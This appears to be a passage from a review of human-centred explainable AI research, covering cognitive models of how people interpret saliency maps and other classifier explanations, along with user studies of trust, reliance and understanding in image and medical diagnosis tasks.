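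The results are also consistent with people simply believing that the robot is usually right. Someone who believes this will also choose the label they think is true, and will do so more reliably for familiar categories. To separate the two beliefs, a researcher could show people photos they find hard and ask how likely the network is to label them correctly. People who project their own difficulty onto the network should expect it to do badly too, while people who simply trust it should still expect it to be right.

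### Bayesian teaching

Yang and colleagues chose their explanations by a method called Bayesian teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson for a simulated learner. Write *x* for the photo, *y* for the label the classifier gave it and *E* for a set of examples. The probability of choosing a set is

*P*(*E*) = *L*(*y* | *x*, *E*) ÷ Σ *L*(*y* | *x*, *E*′)

Here *L* is the probability that the simulated learner gives the photo the label *y* after seeing the examples, and the sum runs over all candidate sets *E*′. The target is the classifier's label, whether or not it is correct.

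Suppose the husky classifier has labelled a husky on snow "wolf", and there are three candidate sets of example images. The learner answers "wolf" with probability 0.9 after seeing wolves on snow and huskies on grass, 0.5 after seeing close-ups of both animals, and 0.2 after seeing wolves on grass and huskies on snow. These probabilities add up to 1.6, so the program chooses the first set with probability 0.9 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.56.

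In the experiment, Yang and colleagues used "helpful" sets with an *L* above 0.8 and "random" sets with *L* values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also applied the same formula to masks that hide parts of a picture, which produced saliency maps. This procedure is mathematically equivalent to RISE, which averages over random masks.

The 15 conditions varied the category names, the examples and the maps. Participants saw either the real category names or just "Category A" and "Category B". They saw helpful examples, random examples or none, and coloured maps, maps that blurred the unimportant regions, or none. Nobody got generic names without examples, because they could only have guessed. The table compares people who saw names, helpful examples and maps with those who saw only the photo and the names.

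| Predictions that matched the network's label (%) | No explanation | Helpful examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Photos the network labelled correctly | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Photos it mislabelled | 32.5 | 44.0 |
| All photos | 49.8 | 55.0 |

The explanations raised overall fidelity by about five points, but this gain depends on how often the network was wrong. If the two groups kept the same success rates on a test where the network classified about 80% of the photos correctly, the group without explanations would score 74.7% and the group with them 71.9%. The explanations help overall only if the network is right less than about 64% of the time.

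The explanations barely helped people tell the network's mistakes from its correct labels. We count a hit when someone expects the true label and the network gave it, and a false alarm when someone expects the true label and the network gave the other one. *d*′ is then 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them. The explanations mainly made people more willing to expect a mistake.

The results for maps across all 15 conditions support the same conclusion. Maps reduced the odds that people would choose the true label by about 35% when the network was wrong and by about 43% when it was right. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in belief projection, because maps can show that the network responds to odd parts of a picture. But a map could also make people suspicious even if they learned nothing about the network from it, and the study had no placebo maps to rule this out.

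Showing examples made no significant difference on average. People predicted the network's correct labels better with helpful examples than with random ones, especially for unfamiliar categories, but helpful examples did not significantly improve predictions of its mistakes. Real category names improved predictions slightly.

The simulated learner had the same weakness. Its probability *L* predicted how well people would do on photos that the network had labelled correctly, but not on photos it had mislabelled. Yang and colleagues built the learner from the same network it was meant to explain, and gave it no tendency to project. Four pictures might lead such a learner to classify a barn as a flagpole, whereas a person can see that it's a barn and may expect the network to label it as one.

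### A model of how people read a saliency map

In 2022, Yang and colleagues built projection into their cognitive model. In their theory, people first project, then compare the map with the one they would draw to justify each label, and shift towards the label whose drawing is more similar to the map.

Bayes' rule combines these two steps. Write *c* for a possible label, *x* for the photo and *e* for the saliency map:

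*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) ÷ Σ *p*(*e* | *c*′, *x*) *P*(*c*′ | *x*)

The *prior*, *P*(*c* | *x*), is the share of people who expect label *c* when they see no map. Yang and colleagues measured it with a separate group of participants. The sum covers the two available labels.

The *likelihood*, *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*), describes how well the map fits label *c*. It comes from work by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as the things become less similar:

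*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp[−λ(1 − *s*)]

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the saliency map and the average map that people draw for label *c*. The parameter λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls, and it is the only one the researchers fit to the data.

For one of their photos, the possible labels were "toaster" and "quill". Using invented numbers, suppose 70% of people expect "toaster" and 30% expect "quill" before seeing a map. The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the drawing for "toaster" and 0.8 to the drawing for "quill", and λ is 5.

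| | Prior | Similarity | exp[−5(1 − *s*)] | Prior × exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| Quill | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.368 | 0.110 |

The factor λ in front of the exponential is the same for both labels, so it cancels out. The predicted share of people who expect "quill" is

0.110 ÷ (0.021 + 0.110) ≈ 0.84

Dividing one row by the other gives a simpler form of the model. The odds of "quill" against "toaster" start at 0.3 ÷ 0.7, and the map multiplies them by exp[λ(*s*<sub>quill</sub> − *s*<sub>toaster</sub>)], which is about 12 here. So only the difference between the two similarities matters.

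This could make the model's prediction wrong for the husky on snow. Suppose people would circle the animal whether they were justifying "husky" or "wolf". A map that highlights only the snow would resemble neither drawing, so both similarities would be close to zero and the map would hardly change the model's prediction that most people answer "husky". But a real viewer might think that a classifier that relies on snow has probably made a mistake, which is how Yang and colleagues had explained the effect of maps a year earlier. The model has no step for this kind of suspicion. It could predict answers for this image correctly only if people who imagine the robot answering "wolf" tend to circle the snow.

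### Testing the model

The test used 89 photos and an ordinary ResNet-50, which had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. As before, participants chose between the true label and another one. After exclusions, 41 people saw only the photos and 46 also saw saliency maps. Two more groups drew on the photos, 65 people for the true label and 72 for the other label.

People who drew for the true label were told to enclose the object, while those who drew for the other label were told to enclose the regions they believed the robot had attended to. The two sets of drawings therefore measure slightly different things. Yang and colleagues also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label because their drawings differed too much from everyone else's. They had registered a stricter rule in advance and relaxed it to keep enough people, but both rules gave similar results.

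Without maps, people expected the true label on 73% of trials. The next table shows how often they predicted the network's label, along with the model's predictions for the group that saw maps. The figures come from the published regression coefficients.

| Predictions that matched the network's label (%) | No map | Map | Model's prediction with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos the network labelled correctly | 86 | 83 | 84 |
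| Photos it mislabelled | 33 | 47 | 45 |

In this experiment, the maps helped people tell mistakes from correct labels, raising *d*′ from about 0.6 to 0.9. The model reproduced both changes closely, although it includes no information about whether the network was right.

Yang and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual fidelity for each photo and found a rank correlation of .86. Much of this correlation probably comes from the prior. A rule that ignored the photos and assumed that 70% of people would expect the true label for every photo would predict a fidelity of 70% where the network was right and 30% where it was wrong. It would therefore rank the photos the network got right above those it got wrong. In the experiment, two factors, whether the network was right and whether people saw a map, together explained 65% of the variation in fidelity.

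The comparison with rival models is more informative. For each photo, the researchers fitted λ to the other 88 and measured the squared error of the prediction for the one they had left out. They tried three rivals, each of which lacked one part of the theory:

| Rival model | What it changes | Extra squared error compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | Ignores the map | 0.014 |
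| Pixel difference | Compares maps by adding up the differences between pixels | 0.005 |
| Beta distribution | Drops the rule that the likelihood rises with similarity | 0.015 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The pixel version kept most of the advantage over the prior alone, so the exact measure of similarity seems to matter less than using one at all. The Beta version did no better than a model that ignores the map.

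The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the map part of the model contributes. The maps changed fidelity by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17. A model that uses only the prior predicts no change, so its average squared error is about

0.08² + 0.17² ≈ 0.035

The full model's error is about 0.021, which is 0.014 lower than without the likelihood. Adding the likelihood removes roughly 40% of the error, and the typical miss falls from about 19 percentage points to 15. The improvement is real and requires only one adjustable number, but it is much less striking than the correlation suggests. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, which no model could predict.

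Fidelity was lower with maps than without on 33 of the 89 photos. A theory of explanation should predict these failures as well as the successes, and Yang and colleagues say that theirs does, but they don't report a separate correlation between the predicted and actual *changes*, which would test this claim directly. Some of the 33 decreases may also be due to chance, because with groups of this size, the standard error of the difference on a single photo can be as large as 11 points.

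### What the group average hides

The model predicts what share of a group will give each answer, but the theory describes what happens in one person's mind, so a group's answers can differ from the model's prediction even if each person follows the theory. Suppose that the 70% who expect "toaster" are certain, and so are the 30% who expect "quill". Bayes' rule can't change a belief held with certainty, so the map would change nobody's mind and the share for "quill" would stay at 30%. The model uses only the average of 0.3, so it would predict 84%. If everybody instead leaned towards "toaster" with 70% confidence, the same map could change most of their minds.

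The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because different people supplied the prior, the drawings and the final answers. A researcher could collect all three from the same person, with gaps long enough that they don't remember their earlier answers. The same explanations do seem to affect people differently. In the 2021 study, people who saw explanations varied more in how well they predicted correct labels and mistakes than people who saw none.

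The model needs a prior and two sets of drawings for every photo, so it can't predict how people will interpret a photo until other people have provided this data. It saves the most work when developers compare many saliency methods on the same photos, because they can reuse the human data for each new map.

### Adding memory and strategies

The 2022 model has no memory of earlier photos, so it can't represent someone who gradually notices that every photo labelled "wolf" shows snow. Two models from 2026 include memory, but they apply to tabular data rather than images.

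Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people predict an AI's output from five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. They first had 20 students think aloud, then turned the strategies they heard into computer models. Most of these work by recalling similar cases. The weight of a remembered case is

*S* = exp(−α*d* + *A*), with *A* = −λ ln(Δ*t*)

where *d* is the distance between the remembered case and the new one, α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Δ*t* is the time since the person saw the case. (This λ is a rate of forgetting and has nothing to do with Yang's.) The researchers set it to 0.5, so a case from four times as long ago counts half as much. If *A* falls below a threshold, the person has forgotten the case. The probability of a label is the share of the total weight that belongs to remembered cases with that label.

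The husky example shows why it matters which features are used to calculate distance. Suppose a person remembers a wolf on snow that the classifier labelled "wolf" four trials ago, and a husky on grass that it labelled "husky" one trial ago. The new photo shows a husky on snow. The distance between two photos is 0 if they match on the feature the person attends to and 1 if they don't, and α is 2.

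| Person attends to | Weight of the wolf on snow | Weight of the husky on grass | Probability of predicting "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| The animal | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Two people with the same two memories can make opposite predictions if they attend to different things. An explanation could therefore change a person's prediction by changing only what they attend to.

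CoAX contains four strategies besides random guessing:

- ignore the explanation and compare cases on the attributes that have best separated the labels so far
- compare cases on the attributes that the explanation marks as important for the current case
- add up the evidence that the attributes provide for and against a label
- look for patterns in the importance scores and ignore the attributes' actual values.

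For the third strategy, the probability of one label is σ(ζ Σ *a*ᵣ*y*ᵣ). Here *a*ᵣ is the importance of attribute *r*, *y*ᵣ is +1 or −1 depending on which label the attribute favours, ζ sets how strongly the total affects the answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

The main study had 335 participants. Those who had trained with explanations predicted better than those who had not, even after the explanations were removed. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the strategies separately to each session of 18 answers and kept the one that fit best, which reveals individual differences that an average would hide. Random guessing best described 14.2% of participants. When people saw how important each attribute was but not which label it favoured, ignoring the explanation was the best-fitting strategy in 22% to 35% of sessions.

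People who also saw the direction of each attribute's influence consistently added up the evidence. The researchers suggest that saliency maps may be harder to interpret for the same reason when they leave out evidence against a label, but they tested this hypothesis only with tables, not images.

Simulated participants reproduced the groups' average accuracy almost perfectly (*r* = .988). However, their settings came from fits to the same people, so this doesn't show that CoAX can predict a new group. The fit to individuals is also less clear than the paper suggests. CoAX gave people's actual answers a higher probability than three machine-learning programs did, but it has several adjustable numbers and was fitted to only 18 answers at a time. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises this flexibility, and lower values are better. When people saw signed evidence, CoAX scored 25.7,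 which is worse than a program that looks up similar cases (22.3) and a small neural network (21.3), although the paper prints CoAX's score in bold as the best.

### Choosing how much effort to make

A second model, CoXAM, represents how people choose between strategies. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people an explanation of an AI that judged wines or mushrooms. The explanation was a decision tree, numerical weights, or a mixture of the two. Participants made 40 predictions, then tried 40 times to change the AI's output by editing one attribute.

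In CoXAM, each fact about the explanation is a separate memory that grows stronger with use:

*A* = ln(Σ Δ*t*ⱼ<sup>−0.5</sup>) − *m* + noise

The sum covers every earlier use of the fact, and *m* is the number of ways the fact differs from what the person is trying to recall. The person remembers the fact if *A* is above a threshold.

To make a prediction, the simulated person gathers evidence until they have enough. If *e* is the strength of the evidence, *a* is the effort they put in and ν is the amount of mental noise, then

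probability of one label = σ(2*ae* ÷ ν²)

average time = (*a* ÷ |*e*|) tanh(*a*|*e*| ÷ ν²)

With *e* = 0.5 and ν = 1, raising the effort from 1 to 2 increases the probability of choosing the label that the evidence favours from 0.73 to 0.88, but takes more than three times as long. CoXAM then gives each strategy a value:

*V* = *U* − γ*T*

*U* is the probability of success, *T* is the expected time and γ is the penalty per second. In the wine task with both kinds of explanation, the predicted time was 9.1 seconds for following the tree and 11.1 seconds for estimating from the weights. If the penalty is one percentage point of accuracy per second, the tree is the better choice unless the weights are more than two points more accurate. CoXAM chose the tree, although the weights were slightly more accurate.

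For predictions, CoXAM's average accuracy across 12 conditions correlated .91 with people's, and the typical difference was 1.8 percentage points. For edits, the correlation was .72 and the typical difference 5.5 points. As with CoAX, the researchers drew the model's settings from fits to the same participants. CoXAM also had a better BIC in five of six comparisons on the prediction task, but a plain decision tree had a better BIC for people who had seen the mushroom tree.

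CoXAM may explain why the edits were hard. By its estimate, people who had seen decision trees made about 43% of their edits by repeating an earlier change, which is quick but often fails. Students in the preliminary study described doing this, which makes the explanation more believable. But the exact percentage depends on CoXAM being right, because nobody recorded which strategy people used on each trial.

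### What a model for pictures would need

Unlike a wine, a photo doesn't come with a list of attributes. Both papers propose first identifying the objects or concepts in the photo, then reasoning about them as if they were attributes in a table. For CoAX, Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest using software that detects or outlines objects. In the CoXAM paper, they add that researchers would have to make assumptions about what the user already knows about the visual world.

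The first stage is likely to be the difficult one. Viewers can disagree about whether a highlighted patch means "snow" or "legs", and an object detector would report whatever it had learned to detect, which might be neither. A model of the viewer requires the concept that each viewer takes from the map, and the researcher would have to measure it, perhaps by asking people to name what the map highlights. Yang and colleagues' approach compares maps by similarity, which has the advantage of not requiring concepts to be named but leaves the ambiguity of the maps unresolved.

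### Why an explanation needs intuitions to work with

All these models assume that people bring some knowledge to an explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that this knowledge is logically necessary for some purposes. They distinguish three things a person may want to know: the true label, the label the classifier gives, and whether the classifier is wrong. They use "intuitions" to mean knowledge about the task, such as what a tumour looks like. These intuitions may be mistaken.

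Two theorems concern explanations that a program computes from the classifier alone. The first is that when people can't see the classifier's label, an explanation can improve their predictions of it even if they have no intuitions, because the explanation carries information about the classifier.

The second theorem covers cases where the person can see the label. Without intuitions, an explanation can't then improve their knowledge of the true label or of whether the classifier is wrong. The argument goes as follows:

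1. The explanation depends only on the classifier and the picture.
2. The classifier's label is already its best guess at the true label, so the explanation contains no further information about the truth.
3. A person who knows nothing about the task has no other source of information, so they can do no better than accept the label.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who can't read any human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the classifier links this string of symbols with the category "sports", but it can't tell whether the link makes sense. A person might catch a mistake by recognising that a highlighted feature is irrelevant, as snow is for identifying wolves, or that it is relevant but should count in the other direction.

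The second step is the weakest because it assumes that a classifier never contains information that could improve its own label. This may not hold for real networks, since Grad-CAM maps helped a small network predict failures in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study. But that network was trained on known failures, which gave it information about the truth that the alien lacks. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations, for instance by reporting how accurate the classifier is when it relies on a certain word.

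Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled the explanations by hand. People were more likely to accept the AI's label when the researchers removed the cues that intuitions depend on, and when the explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers say these results support the theory without testing the theorems directly. Agreement also differs from understanding, since an explanation that matches people's intuitions can persuade them to accept a wrong label.

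Chen and colleagues' first theorem concerns what an ideal reasoner *could* learn, while Yang and colleagues' model predicts what people conclude from one map without practice. This difference explains why the two seem to conflict. In Yang and colleagues' model, an alien asked to circle the evidence for "toaster" and for "quill" would have no reason to draw different maps. Any saliency map would be equally similar to both drawings, so it would never change the alien's prediction. Under the theorem, however, an explanation could help. With feedback, even the alien might notice that maps with a bright left side usually go with "quill". Some of CoAX's participants similarly looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the attributes' values.

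### Explanations that track what the user believes

If intuitions differ between people, the best explanation may differ too. In *Towards the next generation explainable AI that promotes AI-human mutual understanding*, Hsiao and Chan propose giving explanation systems a *theory of mind*, the ability to understand others' behaviour by attributing mental states to them. A system would need to infer how the user performs the task, what the user currently believes about the AI's strategy, and how far they trust it. It could then compare the user's strategy with the AI's and explain the difference, as a teacher would.

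If a user keeps predicting the correct animal for the husky classifier, the system might infer that they are projecting their own judgement onto the classifier, and show them a husky on snow that the classifier labelled "wolf". If they already predicted the classifier's label in such cases, the system could move on to images with white sand.

Parts of this idea are much older. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes Alison Cawsey's EDGE system, which kept a record of what a user knew and how expert they were. It updated the record when the user answered its questions or asked for clarification. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that robotics researchers have more recently chosen explanations by testing them on a simulated user, for example to teach people how a self-driving car behaves. insideHPC's *Using Theory of Mind to improve Human Trust in Artificial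 Intelligence* (2022) describes CX-ToM, from the University of California, Los Angeles, which explains an image-recognition network through a dialogue and uses the user's side of the dialogue to work out what they need to hear.

To test whether tracking a user's beliefs helps, a study needs a fairer comparison than a group that sees no explanation. The comparison group could see explanations that the system chose for somebody else, so that both groups get the same number and kind of explanations but only one gets explanations that fit its members' beliefs.

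A system like this also needs a safeguard against explanations that are convincing but false. If it uses Yang and colleagues' model to find the map that will make the most people expect "quill", it will tend to choose one that looks like the drawing for "quill" and unlike the drawing for "toaster", whatever the network relied on. People who saw such a map would predict this label correctly but learn nothing true about how the network decides. The system should therefore choose only among explanations that have passed a faithfulness test, and the researcher should check people's understanding on new photos without maps.

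## Watching people work with a classifier or choose between classifiers

Some researchers study what people do with a classifier instead of what they say or predict about it. They show people the classifier's label and record whether they accept it, or show them several classifiers and record which one they pick. These tasks are closer to real work than forward simulation is, but people can do well or badly at them for reasons unrelated to how well they understand the classifier.

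### Understanding, trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's belief that the classifier will do its job well, while *reliance* is the behaviour of following its label, especially when one would have chosen another. Neither requires understanding, and people can have one without the other. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers of chest X-rays were more accurate when an AI had filled in part of their report, yet six of the eight said they had little trust in it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians voiced scepticism about AI advice but followed it anyway.

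A person's own skill matters too. In an invented example, the husky classifier labels 80 of 100 photos correctly. Farah accepts or rejects each label, and she believes throughout that the classifier bases its labels on the animal's ears.

| | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| After seeing maps that reassure her | 72 | 2 | 74 |
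| After a lesson on telling wolves from huskies | 76 | 17 | 93 |

The maps make Farah more willing to accept any label. Most labels are right, so her score rises by 18 points, although she still can't tell right labels from wrong ones (her *d*′ is 0 in the first two rows). She would have scored 80 by accepting every label. The lesson raises her *d*′ to 2.68 because she can now identify the animals herself. But she still thinks the classifier decides by the ears, so she would wrongly predict that it will label a wolf on grass "wolf".

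Researchers can separate some of these causes by asking people to label each image before they see the classifier's label. These first labels measure the person's skill. If the two labels differ and the person switches to the classifier's, the switch shows reliance. It helps to count switches to right and wrong labels separately. Researchers still need a separate test of understanding, such as asking people to predict the classifier's label before it appears.

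### Choosing a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues asked about both trust and understanding in their 2016 study of the husky classifier. Their participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students looked at ten photos with the classifier's labels, said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and described how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME explanations for the same photos and answered the same questions again.

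| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These numbers also show that students' trust in the classifier didn't always match their understanding of it. At the start, at least five students neither trusted the classifier nor mentioned the snow. At the end, 25 of the 27 students mentioned the snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one did both.

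The experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked at the photos twice. The later experiment by Colin, Fel and colleagues had an output-only baseline, so it is better evidence that explanations help with this classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose between two text classifiers that separated writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. One had learned from accidental features such as authors' names, and scored 94.0% on the original test but 57.3% on new web pages. The researchers had removed many of these features for the other, which scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People who saw explanations of both side by side were good at picking the second classifier, even though it scored lower on the original test. To choose well, they had to notice which words each classifier used and know that a name is a poor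 guide to the topic, so the task tests knowledge of the subject as well as understanding of the classifier.

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a similar task with three image classifiers. On ImageNet, the Swin Transformer labels 84.1% of photos correctly, VGG-16 71.6% and AlexNet 56.5%. All three had given the same labels to the five photos participants saw, so only the explanations differed. Participants had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new photos. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

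The 60 participants had no background in explainable AI. Each saw one kind of saliency explanation: LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among parts of the picture. Between two rounds of the test, a third of them read about the explanation for 15 minutes. The others discussed it with a chatbot, either LLaVA-1.5 or EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained to answer questions about explanations. Averaging the published results over the four kinds of explanation gives these scores:

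| Between the tests | Correct choices before (%) | Correct choices after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 45 | 47 |
| Conversation with LLaVA-1.5 | 46 | 54 |
| Conversation with EMCEE | 46 | 67 |

The improvement differed significantly between the groups (*p* = .007), though only five people had each combination of explanation and activity. The kind of explanation mattered even more. People who talked to EMCEE went from 80% to 92% with Grad-CAM and from 20% to 44% with Integrated Gradients.

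It is less clear what these people learned. The researchers had selected photos for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, ones that highlighted several distinctive features of the object and little else. A participant could therefore succeed by picking the map that covered the animal best, a rule that would fail if an accurate classifier had untidy maps. Between the tests, all participants also studied an explanation of the Swin Transformer, which was the right answer. The group that only read about it hardly improved, but discussing its map may have helped the others recognise similar ones.

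Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations don't always reflect how a classifier works. They tested whether people could use an explanation that did contain the necessary information. The scores measure this, but they don't show that participants could predict the classifier's mistakes or say how the Swin Transformer recognises an animal.

### Accepting a label or spotting an error

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 950 crowd workers. One was Grad-CAM, and the other three came from networks designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of a picture and shows it as a heat map. ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with patches from training photos, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

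In the *agreement task*, people saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the *distinction task*, they saw explanations for four possible labels and tried to pick the correct one. Most studies used photos of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations instead of their knowledge of birds. The table shows the results for birds. The last column covers only photos that the network had classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The *d*′ values come from the published group averages.

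| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | *d*′ | Correct choice out of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 0.15 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 0.50 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 0.53 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 0.09 | 33.8 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. But no group did the agreement task without an explanation. The researchers left out such a group because, with the species names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The group would still have shown how often people accept a prediction by default. Without it, we can't tell how much of the acceptance came from the explanations.

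Grad-CAM ranked near last in the agreement task but first in the distinction task. One possible reason is that people recognise a weak map more easily next to three others than on its own.

For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also said which of the four labels they thought the network had chosen. When the network had misclassified a bird, people with Grad-CAM maps identified the network's choice 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time. They could often tell which label the network had chosen, but not that it was wrong. BagNet always chooses the label with the most strongly activated map, yet people identified its choice only 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

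The methods based on training patches had a different problem. People's ratings of how similar two patches were barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (*r* = 0.06). Someone can follow a decision tree correctly and still misjudge this network, because it can give a high similarity score to patches that look different to them.

People still valued the explanations. They said they would prefer a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, with the larger figure for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after seeing their results, as Chromik and colleagues' participants had done with the loan model.

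In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) let 320 participants use what they already knew to decide whether a classifier's labels were right. Participants saw a photo with ResNet-34's label and confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a placebo map of whatever stood out in the photo, or the three most similar training photos with the same label. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

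| Shown besides the label and confidence | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Placebo map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photos | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Showing people similar photos worked significantly better than Grad-CAM on everyday categories, but on dogs it worked significantly worse than showing no explanation. A bee eater looks quite different from photos of lorikeets, so people could see that the label "lorikeet" was wrong, but two breeds of dog can look so alike that the photos seem to confirm a wrong label.

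These averages come from a test in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of the wrong ones were for adversarial images, which the researchers altered slightly to fool the network. When they left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, similar photos became the best aid for dogs, at 82.9%. A program that accepted every label above a certain confidence scored 81.1%. Nguyen and colleagues report that explanations, apart from the placebo maps, tended to make people accept more labels. As with Farah, accepting more labels helps when most are right and hurts when most are wrong, which may be why the result reversed.

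The placebo maps are the best evidence that joint accuracy doesn't measure understanding. On ordinary photos of everyday categories, ResNet-34 alone scored 80.8%, people who saw only its label and confidence scored 84.8%, and people with maps scored up to 88.8%. The placebo group also scored about six to eight points higher than ResNet-34, but the placebo maps contained no information about the classifier, so people could not have learned from them how it decides.

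### Studies with doctors

Doctors can often judge a medical image for themselves, so it is harder to tell whether they caught an error because they understood the AI or because they knew the disease. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured separately whether people could predict the AI's diagnosis and whether they accepted it. The participants were seven radiology residents and a medical student, and the AI looked for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

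Participants first diagnosed an X-ray themselves. They then saw four example X-rays chosen by Bayesian teaching, two the AI had diagnosed correctly and two it had misdiagnosed, along with saliency maps. Finally, they saw a saliency map of the original X-ray and predicted the AI's diagnosis. On average, they predicted six of eight diagnoses correctly. The AI was wrong on four of the eight, so a radiologist who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and always predicted that the AI would agree would have scored four. Participants' predictions also tracked the AI's diagnoses after the researchers controlled for participants' own diagnoses.

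However, the map showed the AI's estimated probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and the AI calculated its diagnosis from those same estimates, so a bright patch nearly revealed the answer. The study also had no group without explanations. It therefore shows that doctors can read these maps, but not that they learned how the AI decides.

In the rest of the experiment, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They certified it after 46 of 64 correct diagnoses and 25 of 64 wrong ones. Folke and colleagues interpret this as appropriate trust, but the decisions mostly followed whether participants agreed with the diagnosis. Participants also gave agreement as their reason for 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. The exceptions are more informative about understanding. In five cases, participants agreed with the AI but refused to certify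 it, for example because it had looked in the wrong place or did badly on lungs that had been operated on.

Two recent studies report that explanations improved diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. With the AI's label alone, their average accuracy across the two categories was 79.9%. It rose to 82.7% when they saw the same images again with explanations added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. Explanations always came second, so seeing the images twice may account for some of the gain.

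Greater reliance on the AI may also have contributed. In the cases with eye-tracking data, the dermatologists agreed with the AI 85.5% of the time at first and 87.4% with explanations. The AI scored 86.5% on its own test set, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise their accuracy. Chanda and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict the AI's mistakes.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) also used a fixed order. Three radiologists read 912 scans without Grad-CAM and then again with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%.

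Evidence from other studies is less favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians. In one of the most rigorous, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The further gain from the maps was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, the maps would have seemed to produce a benefit that came almost entirely from the prediction. In another study, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate AI with Grad-CAM during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

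Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect doctors from wrong AI predictions. Two found that they did, and both had designed their explanations for that purpose. Two found harm, including one in which clinicians agreed with the AI on 86% of deliberately misclassified cases. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) likewise reports that half of the physicians surveyed trusted false diagnoses across the explanations tested.

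Distrust isn't evidence of understanding either. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), radiologists complained that saliency maps were too broad and marked irrelevant areas, and five of the seven fully distrusted the AI. Their distrust may have been justified, but a poor map could come from a poor classifier or a poor saliency method, and we can't tell which from their ratings.

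### Why results depend on the task

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results. Separating tasks in which people judge the AI from tasks in which they judge the picture helps explain much of the disagreement.

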